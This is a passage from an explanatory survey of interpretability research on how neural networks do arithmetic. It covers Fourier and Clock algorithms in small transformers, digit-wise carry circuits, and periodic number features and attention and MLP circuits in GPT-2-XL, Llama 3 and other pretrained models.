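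"A Toy Model of Universality" proposed a general version of the Clock algorithm based on representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices for $a$ and $b$ gives the matrix for their combination. In modular addition, the matrix for $a$ can be a rotation by the angle $w_k a$, and each frequency $k$ gives a different representation. According to the paper, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them in the MLP, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. The trace is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity matrix. For rotations, the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is the Clock formula.

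In Chughtai and colleagues' main network for the 120 rearrangements, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The sign representation assigns each rearrangement 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number, while the standard representation assigns it a 4 × 4 matrix. When the researchers removed the product of the standard matrices from the neurons, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the product for sign raised the loss only to 0.0009.

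Chughtai and colleagues found the same general algorithm for all seven groups, in both transformers and plain MLPs, but the choice of representations varied. Over 50 training runs on the rearrangements of five objects, most networks learned two representations, usually sign and standard, but some learned different ones or more than two. Sign consistently came first, while the order of the rest varied. The researchers had expected networks to prefer representations with small matrices and were surprised that many learned larger ones. They called this overall pattern weak universality, meaning that networks use features from the same family, but one cannot predict which ones a given network will use.

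Nanda and colleagues found that the key frequencies a network uses for modular addition vary between runs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this variation as a lottery within each neuron, in which several frequencies compete. The winner depends on how strong each frequency is at random initialization and how well its phases line up.

### Is it all one algorithm?

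McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs all implement the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The theorem states that when a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, the remainders modulo each factor together determine the remainder modulo the whole product. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, one can add their remainders modulo 7 (1 + 2 = 3) and modulo 13 (11 + 12 = 23, which leaves 10). The remainder 3 modulo 7 narrows the answer to 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 87. The remainder 10 modulo 13 narrows it to 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 10 is in both lists, so 50 + 51 is 10 modulo 91. Each of these lists of evenly spaced numbers is a coset.

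A neuron that follows a wave can pick out cosets. Modulo 66, the wave with $k=11$ repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and all other multiples of 6, which form a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, the same wave repeats every 6.09 numbers, so its values at 6 and 12 are close to its value at 0, but the match gets worse for larger multiples of 6. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that lie close together on the wave's circle. They prove that a first-layer neuron that follows a single wave fires only on an approximate coset containing the right answer. Each frequency therefore narrows down the candidates, and the summed logits are highest for the one number consistent with all the frequencies. This is how one wave could cancel the near misses of another in the network of Nanda and colleagues.

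The analogy also suggests how many frequencies a network needs. If a network learns $m$ random frequencies with equal weights, their theorem states that with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus and $\delta$ sets the size of the lead. For $n = 113$, six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead above 0.6. Each tenfold increase in the modulus adds only about two more. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, both prime and composite, and the number of frequencies they counted did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

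They also replaced neurons with fitted waves in MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, under many training settings. This usually left accuracy intact, although beyond the first layer of a transformer they had to include waves in $a+b$ as well as separate waves in $a$ and $b$. With modulus 66, all types of network favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. This is the most direct evidence for the comparison with the theorem, because an account based only on circles does not obviously explain the preference.

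This may not make Clock and Pizza the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. But a Pizza network reduced to one circle fails on numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle, and a Clock network doesn't, so predicting errors still requires knowing which one a network has learned. The theorem also can't split up the problem when the modulus is prime, so McCracken and colleagues claim only an approximate version of it. Their account assumes that each neuron follows one frequency, which holds less well in narrow networks.

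The extension to other groups is so far a conjecture. McCracken and colleagues rely on Stander and colleagues (2024), who studied networks trained on rearrangements. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team found circuits built on cosets where Chughtai and colleagues had seen matrix multiplication. Both teams had trained their networks in the same way, so they disagree about what the networks compute. McCracken and colleagues did not test the many groups between modular addition and rearrangements.

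*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) traces the difference between network types to the first layer. Each neuron there responds to a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$, and how the two waves line up determines the shape of the later representations. The disc of a Pizza network is a flattened version of a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface that two independent angles trace out. The logits of the different network types still tend to have the same geometry.

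Training may favour waves because they give the largest margin for weights of a given total size. The margin is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one, and the total size is held fixed because a network can increase any margin by scaling up its weights. According to McCracken and colleagues, Morwani and colleagues (2023) proved that in simplified networks with one hidden layer, each neuron in the largest-margin solution follows a single frequency, and the solution uses every available frequency.

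The proof fits plain one-layer MLPs, which learn all the frequencies. But if it applied to the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which had modulus 113, that network would have learned all 56 frequencies, and they found only five. McCracken and colleagues observed that the number drops to a handful when they add a second hidden layer or let the network learn its embeddings. Their own theorem shows that a handful is enough, but they do not know why trained networks learn so few.

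### Adding digit by digit

In all these tasks, each element is a single token, and so is the answer. In ordinary addition of long numbers, however, each digit has its own token and the network has to deal with carries. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on sums such as 54321 + 77779. Training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums, too few for memorisation to work. The network had to produce the digits of the answer from left to right.

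Quirke and Barez broke addition into operations on single columns. Base Add gives the sum of two digits modulo 10. Make Carry 1 checks whether the two digits add up to 10 or more, and Make Sum 9 checks whether they add up to exactly 9, in which case the column passes on any carry it receives. To produce the thousands digit, the model uses one head to compute Base Add on the thousands column, a second to check the hundreds column for a carry or a sum of 9, and a third to check the tens column for a carry. The MLP then combines the results.

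Switching off the Base Add head raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while switching off either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. When Quirke and Barez switched off all the heads at one position, usually only one digit of the answer was wrong. They assume that the MLP has memorised the 60 possible combinations of the three heads' results, but did not test this.

A network that computes each answer digit using columns no more than two places to its right will miss longer chains of carries. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the hundreds and tens columns both add up to 9, and the carry that makes the leading digit 1 starts in the units column. The hundreds and tens alone give the network no basis for writing that 1. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that loss would be high on such sums, and then confirmed it. The network could handle 45 + 55 = 100, where the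 chain is shorter.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, removed this weakness by adding a second layer and training more on long carry chains. Adding heads or training on more of the hard sums had not lowered the loss of a one-layer network. The deeper networks give each column one of three states: 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U, for uncertain, if its digits add up to 9. To combine two neighbouring columns, the network keeps the left one's state unless it is U, and then it uses the right one's. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are both U and the units are 1, so the combined state is 1 and the answer begins with 1. The units column is never U because nothing to its right can carry into it, so combining all the columns always gives 1 or 0.

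Subtraction works similarly, with borrows instead of carries. If a column's two digits are equal, whether it borrows depends on the column to its right. Every digit of the answer also depends on whether the result is negative, so in a problem such as 325 − 329 the network must resolve the borrows before it can write anything. Networks trained on both addition and subtraction used many of the same components for the two operations.

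Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. Of these, 27 did addition, alone or with subtraction, and an automated search found the parts required by the proposed algorithm in all 27, though the heads that did each job varied between networks. Because the search looks for parts that fit the algorithm, it could find them even in a network that mainly relies on something else. A stricter test kept only the parts that the search had found and replaced everything else with averages. In one five-digit addition network, this preserved 94% of the accuracy, while keeping a random selection of the same size preserved none. On subtraction, the retained parts did much worse until the researchers restored about ten heads that the search had missed. Quirke and colleagues did their most detailed causal tests on only four networks and make no claim about large language models.

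Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that two-layer networks that process the whole sum at once divide the computation in a comparable way. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. The attention in the second layer then determines where a carry is needed, and the last MLP adds it.

These studies describe the role of each component, but not how the network computes Base Add. Base Add is addition modulo 10, so a network could do it by representing digits as points on circles. A small lookup table would also work, since there are only 100 possible pairs of digits.

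### Multiplication and the effect of training

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two networks, each with two layers and four heads, to multiply four-digit numbers. The first was trained in the standard way, on problems and answers, and got about 1% of the products right. A network with twelve layers did no better. The second was trained with a method called implicit chain-of-thought and got all 1,000 test problems right. Its training examples at first included written working, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34, and the researchers removed eight tokens of this working at each stage until only the problem and answer remained.

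Both networks wrote the answer from the units upwards, so each carry came from columns they had already written. Multiplication is still difficult because a digit can depend on many products. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the network writes 0 and carries 1, and the hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carry. With four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on four products in its own column and on six more through the carry. The standard network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the hundreds digit, but never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest.

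The successful network spread the work over several positions. At each position, heads in the first layer attend to one digit from each number and store the sum of the two digits' vectors. Later parts of the network still have to compute the digits' product from this sum. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer collect the stored results for that digit from the earlier positions. A linear probe could recover the running total of each column much more accurately from this network than from the standard one.

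Bai and colleagues also found Fourier features. In the last layer of the successful network, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form a second, parallel to the first. Six terms (a constant, a sine and cosine of period 10, a sine and cosine of period 5, and a marker for odd or even) explained 99% of the variance in that layer and 84% in the embeddings. The evidence from the embeddings is weaker than it looks, because with only ten digits to fit, six terms would explain about 56% of the variance in random values on average. The last layer of the standard network showed no obvious pattern.

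Bai and colleagues showed that the standard network had the capacity to multiply but did not learn to. They trained a network with the same two layers, without written working, and added a penalty whenever two of its heads failed to predict the running total. This network reached 99% accuracy and developed similar attention patterns, along with a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once. The penalty is specific to multiplication because designing it requires knowing which intermediate value to supervise. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the problem as a single line, which creates the distant connections. It also argues that a network with 321 parameters can multiply if the digit products are laid out in a grid and each step uses only neighbouring cells.

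The two-layer networks differed only in their training, so size can't explain why one learned to multiply and the other didn't. In modular addition, holding the attention constant was enough to replace the Clock algorithm with Pizza. In ordinary addition, networks have to carry, so they learned column-by-column routines that the Clock algorithm doesn't use. So even among small networks, an algorithm found in one may not appear in another with a different task or training recipe.

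## How GPT-2-XL combines rough size with remainders

GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, and its pretraining on a large amount of ordinary text had already included numbers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on addition with 50 passes through a set of 27,400 sums. Each sum added two numbers up to 260 and used one of five wordings, such as "Total of 15 and 93" or "Put together 15 and 93". The limit of 260 kept every answer within the single-token range, which ends at 520. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of held-out sums correctly.

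Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model combines the answer's approximate size with its remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. They call computing the size "approximation" and computing the remainders "classification".

### Following 15 + 93 through the layers

Zhou and colleagues first applied the logit lens to the residual stream after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring number is seldom the right answer but is often within 10 of it, and later layers correct the remaining error. They take this gradual improvement as a sign that the model calculates, because they would expect a memorised answer to appear at a particular layer, as happens when a language model recalls a country's capital. However, a memorised answer could also build up over several layers. The model's accuracy on held-out sums is stronger evidence of calculation, although the pretraining text may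 have contained some of those sums.

For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", where the answer is 108, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of even numbers. The attention output in layer 40 raises the logits of numbers that have the same remainder as 108 modulo 5 and modulo 10, and the effect of the MLP in layer 45 also depends on the remainder modulo 10. Most MLP layers give higher logits to numbers close to 108 than to numbers far away.

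A Fourier transform of these logits separates the two patterns. Wave number $k$ has period $520/k$, so the wave with $k=1$ spans the whole range of answers, the wave with $k=52$ repeats every ten numbers, and the wave with $k=260$ alternates between even and odd. Zhou and colleagues count waves with $k \geq 50$ as high-frequency, which means periods of 10.4 or less and so includes the last-digit wave. Averaged over the test sums, the last 15 layers have high-frequency peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLP outputs also contain strong low-frequency waves, but the attention outputs do not. On whole numbers, a wave with period 2.5 repeats every 5 steps, so it carries information about the remainder modulo 5, like the wave with period 5.

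These peaks alone would prove little, because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for its embeddings and its unembedding matrix, and the number vectors in GPT-2-XL have strong waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Multiplying such a matrix by almost any vector tends to produce logits with those periods too. Better evidence would be that the waves peak in the right place, which changes from one sum to the next. Zhou and colleagues checked this for period 2 by deleting all the other waves from the output of every layer. The model could no longer add, but its answers were still correctly even or odd in 99.59% of cases.

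### Why the model needs slow and fast waves

The table gives the scores for a few candidate answers, assuming that each wave peaks exactly at 108 and all waves have equal strength.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 2.5 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Total of these four | Period 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 109 | −1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.69 | 0.9999 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.9997 |
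| 113 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.998 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.993 |
| 208 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.35 |

The four fast waves give 108 a lead of at least 3.19 over every number with a different last digit, but they can't separate it from 118, 208 or any other number ending in 8. The slowest wave puts 208 far below 108, but it scores 109 only 0.00007 lower than 108, so a tiny error in the position of the wave's peak would change the answer.

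The fast waves fix the last digit, so the slow waves only have to choose between candidates that are ten apart. If the correct answer is 108 and the slow waves' combined peak lies at 111, the model still answers correctly, because 108 is three steps away and 118 is seven. If the peak drifts to 114, then 118 is closer and the answer is wrong by exactly 10. The slow waves can therefore be off by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer. But they have to be strong, or there have to be several of them, because a single wave of period 520 separates the scores of 108 and 118 by only 0.007. A wave of period 52 would separate them by 0.65.

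Zhou and colleagues found that the model's slow waves are imprecise. When they left only the wave of period 520 in the layer outputs, the model answered fewer than 4% of the test sums correctly, and its answers formed a bell curve around the right one. They explain that placing a wave of period 520 exactly means choosing among 520 classes, compared with only two for a wave of period 2. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves in the final logits, which included both slow and fast ones, were enough to make 108 the highest-scoring number.

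In ordinary addition, slow waves represent a number's rough size, and the fast waves in GPT-2-XL line up with decimal digits. The network that added modulo 113 had no wave for size, and its frequencies were arbitrary.

### Removing the waves

To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out. The filter replaces each output vector with the closest vector whose number logits contain none of the unwanted waves. They applied it to the attention outputs, the MLP outputs or both, in all layers at once. Without the filter, accuracy was 99.7%.

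| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency (slow) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High-frequency (fast) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors match the roles of the missing waves. When the MLPs lost their slow waves, the wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right but the size was wrong. When attention lost its fast waves, every error was smaller than 6, which left the size roughly right but made the last digit wrong.

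The high-frequency filter deletes about 210 of the 260 waves, four times as many as the low-frequency filter, but applying it to the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. The number of waves removed therefore doesn't explain the pattern. The filter experiment is the best evidence in the paper because knowing which waves are missing lets us predict both the kind and the number of mistakes.

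The table gives less support to the idea that the MLPs only estimate size and attention only finds remainders. Removing the fast waves from attention lowers accuracy by about 21 points, and removing them from the MLPs lowers it by under 2. If the two contributions were independent, removing both should lower accuracy by about 23 points, but it falls by more than 72. Each must therefore be able to replace much of what the other provides. The same holds for slow waves. The model seems not to need them in attention as long as the MLPs have theirs, but once the MLPs have lost them, removing them from attention as well lowers accuracy from 35.9% to 5.9%. Zhou and colleagues wrote in an early version of the paper that the MLPs alone mainly do the approximating, but in the conference version they credit attention with a contribution too.

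Zhou and colleagues' description of attention as performing modular addition also goes further than their experiment. At the position of "93", the model's layers can already draw on information about 15, so they could work out the last digit of the sum there, and later attention layers could copy it to the end of the prompt. Filtering the attention outputs would do the same damage whether attention computed the digit or only copied it. The experiments established which waves the layers write and that the answer depends on them. They did not test for the products of sines and cosines that identify the Clock algorithm in small networks, so they don't show how GPT-2-XL gets from the waves of 15 and 93 to the waves of 108.

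### The same architecture without pretraining

GPT-2-XL is far larger than the toy models, so its method might come from its size rather than its pretraining. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights on the same sums, with 500 passes through the training set instead of 50. This model reached 94.44% accuracy on the test set. Neither its embeddings nor its layer outputs had peaks at periods 2, 5 or 10, and its answers depended almost entirely on the MLP in layer 40.

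All of the network's answers were within 2 of the correct sum. It had apparently learned to estimate size more precisely than the pretrained model does in its middle layers, but it had no way to correct the last small error. With only 521 possible answers, a good enough estimate of size can be exactly right 94% of the time, even without remainders.

Zhou and colleagues traced the difference to the pretrained token embeddings in a second experiment. GPT-2-small, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% accuracy when they trained it from scratch. They then gave it the pretrained model's token embeddings, froze them, and trained all the other weights from random values. Accuracy rose to 100%, the network learned much faster, and the result was the same for five random seeds. The conference version of the paper adds that the outputs of most layers now had the familiar periods.

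So a smaller network with good number vectors did better than one twelve times its size without them. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the waves. Pretrained vectors also group numbers by size, and because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to score its answers, freezing them also fixed part of the output. A sharper test would compare the pretrained embeddings with a copy that had only the fast waves removed. Fu and colleagues cite later work by Zhou's group in which building Fourier features into the number embeddings by hand improved arithmetic learning, which is some evidence that the waves help.

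Modular addition requires a network to wrap around, whereas sums of single-token numbers never wrap. This difference may explain why GPT-2-XL failed to find remainders when trained from scratch, although the much smaller network of Nanda and colleagues discovered its waves without pretraining. Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with transformers of 300 million parameters, trained on every sum of two numbers that stays below 1,000. The outcome depended on the random seed and on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. With AdamW, a common optimizer, the network grokked under one seed and never generalised under the other. With Muon, a newer one, it developed waves, but at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. The GPT-2-XL result is therefore probably one of several that training from scratch can produce, and not a fixed property of the architecture.

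### Where periods 2, 5 and 10 come from

If practice on single-token sums doesn't reliably produce these periods, something in ordinary text must produce them. To find it, Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on ten billion tokens of educational web pages, changing one feature of the text or the model at a time. For each version, they checked for the spikes and measured how well a linear probe could read the remainders.

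Numbers appear in writing with uneven frequency, presumably because people favour round ones, and this is enough to produce the spikes at 2, 5 and 10. In one version of the training text, Fu and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, so that "12 months" might become "40 months". The spikes remained, even though this preserved only how common each number is and removed any link between a number and its context.

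Readable remainders need more than that. The table gives the probe's score for the last digit, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| No more than eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
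| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

No single source of information accounts for the full score. A model that never sees two numbers together can still learn a good deal from the words around each. Replacing the numbers with a sequence from elsewhere keeps realistic runs of numbers but breaks their link to the words, which leaves a weaker signal. Longer context and seeing more numbers at once both help. The score and the spikes rose smoothly during training, without the late jump that Nanda and colleagues saw.

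The architecture also matters. Two recent alternatives to the transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored between about 70 and 80 on the unaltered text, depending on the optimizer. Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 did not raise its score above chance, but when Fu and colleagues gave it residual connections like a transformer's, its score for the last digit rose to 39. The best model scored 96.1 for remainders modulo 2 and 63.5 for remainders modulo 5, but close to chance for 3, 7 and 9. The last digit of a decimal number is enough to determine its remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, while finding its remainder modulo 7 requires division.

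Training on arithmetic alone can produce the same features if the numbers span several tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of up to nine digits, using a tokenizer that splits numbers into three-digit chunks, so the model has to compute each chunk of the answer modulo 1000. With both optimizers, the embeddings developed sharp spikes and almost perfect scores for 2, 5 and 10. To check that this came from the chunking and not the length of the numbers, they trained on six-digit sums with two tokenizers. The features appeared with three-digit chunks but not with a tokenizer that gave most six-digit numbers a single token.

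The periods also depend on the number base. Transformers trained on six-digit sums in base 15 developed readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, but those trained in base 16 developed none. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem: 10 and 15 split into coprime factors (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), but 16 is a power of 2 and does not. Three bases are little evidence for a general rule, but the results show that the periods 2, 5 and 10 are not special outside decimal notation.

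Fu and colleagues criticized Zhou's team for inferring structure from spikes, but in GPT-2-XL the spikes were a reliable sign. When Fu's team probed the original model's number embeddings, before any fine-tuning on sums, the scores were 99.8 for the remainder modulo 2, 98.4 for modulo 5 and 99.4 for modulo 10. Scores for modulo 3, 7 and 9 were no better than chance, but some larger models do better. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 84.4 for modulo 7 and 92.0 for modulo 9.

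A model may not use remainders for addition even if they can be read from its embeddings. To test whether they help, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their pretrained models on six- and nine-digit sums. The model pretrained on unaltered text learned faster than the one pretrained with random numbers, although both had spikes. This fits the idea that usable remainders speed up learning, but the second model's pretraining data also lacked all the other information about numbers that text can provide, including their order.

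### A circle for each digit

Periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found similar circles for the tens and hundreds digits in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

They started from the models' mistakes. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama's errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. A model that only estimated size would mostly miss by small amounts. Llama also made mistakes when picking the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. Its error rate was 6% when they differed in the units digit, 3% in the tens, and 8% in the hundreds. If the model compared sizes directly, pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest.

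Levy and Geva then trained a probe for each digit. Each probe maps the model's activations to a point on a circle with ten positions, one for each value of the digit, and the point's angle gives the predicted digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. From the third layer on, the probes recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. When Levy and Geva wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%, though base 5 did somewhat better. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time. Digit circles are expected in Mistral, which reads numbers one digit per token, but less so in Llama, whose number tokens don't show their digits.

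For the units digit, this circle is the same as a Fourier feature of period 10. For the tens digit, Levy and Geva's circle places all the numbers from 340 to 349 at one point, while a Fourier circle of period 100 would spread them over about a tenth of a turn. But any pattern that repeats every 100 numbers is a sum of waves whose periods fit a whole number of times into 100. The digit circles and the Fourier features could therefore be two descriptions of the same activations, and a successful probe for one doesn't rule out the other.

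To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the activation along the two directions of one digit's circle. This is half a turn on a circle of ten, which shifts the digit by 5, so reversing the tens digit should change the answer to 325. The answer was exactly as predicted in 10% of cases for the tens digit and in 15% for the units and the hundreds. About half of the answers were at least close, for example with the changed digit off by one. An intervention that treated numbers as lying on a straight line by size produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time. The circles thus have some effect on the answer, but these success rates leave much unexplained, especially as Levy and Geva had to enlarge the change by a factor of 19 to reach them. They suggest that the model may hold other representations of the same number, or that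 some information moves on before the third layer, where they intervened.

A model may use digits because, as Levy and Geva point out, they tolerate noise. If a model stores 120 only as a size, an error of 1% turns it into 121. The same error is too small to turn any digit into its neighbour when each digit is stored on its own circle, so the model can in effect round it away. The fast waves give GPT-2-XL the same advantage. Levy and Geva guess that models use base 10 because the training text often requires them to use a number's digits, which agrees with what Fu and colleagues found by altering the text.

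### Models that had no practice on sums

Zhou and colleagues ran their filter experiment on a fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuning on addition might have created the method they found. Probes of the original GPT-2-XL show that the periodic embeddings existed before fine-tuning, but not whether the original model uses them to add.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two models that they did not fine-tune, GPT-J (six billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). Neither could do the task unaided, so each prompt began with four solved examples. The layer outputs again had a few dominant waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the last 15 layers of both models. Of GPT-J's wrong answers, 93% were off by a multiple of 10, as were 73% of Phi-2's. So were all the errors they found in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 87% of those in Google's PaLM-2, although they could examine only these three models'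 answers, not their activations.

The evidence from GPT-J and Phi-2 is weaker than the evidence from GPT-2-XL, although Zhou and colleagues call it strong. They did not filter waves out of either model, so they did not show that the answers depend on the waves. The periods in the layer outputs may partly reflect the number vectors in the unembedding matrix. The errors are evidence against a method based on size alone, which would produce answers off by 1 or 2, as the network trained from scratch did. But a model that added column by column and missed a carry would also be wrong by exactly 10 or 100, without using any waves. The errors therefore suggest that the models find the last digit separately from the rest, but they are little evidence of how the models find it.

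Later experiments on models without fine-tuning fill part of this gap. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that addition in three mid-sized models depends on a helix that combines such circles with a straight line for size. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, changed the answers of Llama 3.1 8B by resetting waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 in one of its layers. These interventions and the results from GPT-J and Phi-2 make it unlikely that fine-tuning created the periodic features or their use in addition. But Zhou and colleagues measured the separate roles of attention and MLPs only in GPT-2-XL, and they expect that other models may use the same features in a more complicated way.

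## How Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J answer with a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied four pretrained models without training them further on arithmetic: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-J, and Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics". Many MLP neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it, and the right answer scores highest because it fits the most patterns.

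Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", with no solved examples before it. The operands ranged from 0 to 300, and the answer had to be a single token. This ruled out negative answers, as well as answers above about 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in the other two. Division kept only the whole part of the result, so 45 ÷ 4 gave 11. The models differed greatly in how often they were right:

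| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Pythia and GPT-J are worse at division than their scores suggest, because half of the division prompts have the answer 0. Nikankin and colleagues searched for the mechanism using only prompts that a model had answered correctly, so their analysis of subtraction in Pythia covers only the 4% of cases in which the model succeeds. Most of their detailed results come from Llama 3 8B.

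### An earlier map of the information flow

The search built on *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023), which had traced the layers of GPT-J that matter for arithmetic. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model two solved examples followed by a question such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output from a question with different numbers. This had large effects in three places: the first MLP layer at the positions of the two numbers, and, at the last token, the attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

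A large effect could mean that a layer carries either the operands or the result. To tell these apart, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the patching with pairs of questions that have different operands but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching these pairs should still have an effect at a layer that carries the operands, but not at one that carries only the result. The attention layers kept roughly the same pattern of effects. At the last token, the share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) that came from MLPs in the second half of the model fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. In three other models, it fell from 33–44% to 5–8%.

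These late MLPs mattered much less in tasks without calculation. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention brings the operands to the last token and the late MLPs then produce the result, but they didn't explain how the MLPs do this.

They also found that before fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B had no strong late MLP effect on questions with three operands, except in the last layer. After fine-tuning on such questions, it answered about 40% of them correctly, and the effect appeared in its middle and late layers. Fine-tuning on arithmetic can therefore change which parts of a model matter, which is a reason to be careful with fine-tuned models.

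### Finding the circuit

Nikankin and colleagues patched every MLP layer and every attention head at every position. For "226 − 68 =", they might take the replacement from "21 + 17 =", so that the operation changed as well as the numbers. If $r$ is the original answer (158) and $r'$ is the other prompt's answer (38), the effect of a patch is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1,$$

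where $P$ is a probability before the patch and $P^*$ the probability after it. Suppose that a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The first fraction is then 3 and the second is 1.5, so the effect is 1.25. Most of this comes from a tiny probability that tripled, which looks like a weakness in the measure. However, Nikankin and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of components when they used logits instead of probabilities.

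The resulting circuit resembles the one Stolfo and colleagues described, but it is specified down to individual attention heads. In Llama 3 8B, six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, with a faithfulness of 0.96 to 0.98. Multiplication required 20 heads to reach 0.90. Three heads were common to all four operations. One in layer 2 copied the operator to the equals sign, one in layer 15 copied the second operand there, and one in layer 16 copied the first.

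These heads might have been copying partial results that the model had already computed at earlier positions. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by blocking attention into the positions the heads copy from. For the head that copies the second operand, the position of "68" received nothing from "226". The circuit performed just as well, so the heads deliver the two operands separately and the model has to combine them at the equals sign. Zhou and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2-XL had not ruled out that attention copied a last digit the model had worked out earlier.

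The first MLP layer adds information about each number before the heads copy it. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers ending in 8. About 1% of the neurons in this layer were enough to keep the circuit's faithfulness high. At this stage each neuron depends on only one token, so it can encode information about 226 or 68 but not about their difference.

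### From layers to single neurons

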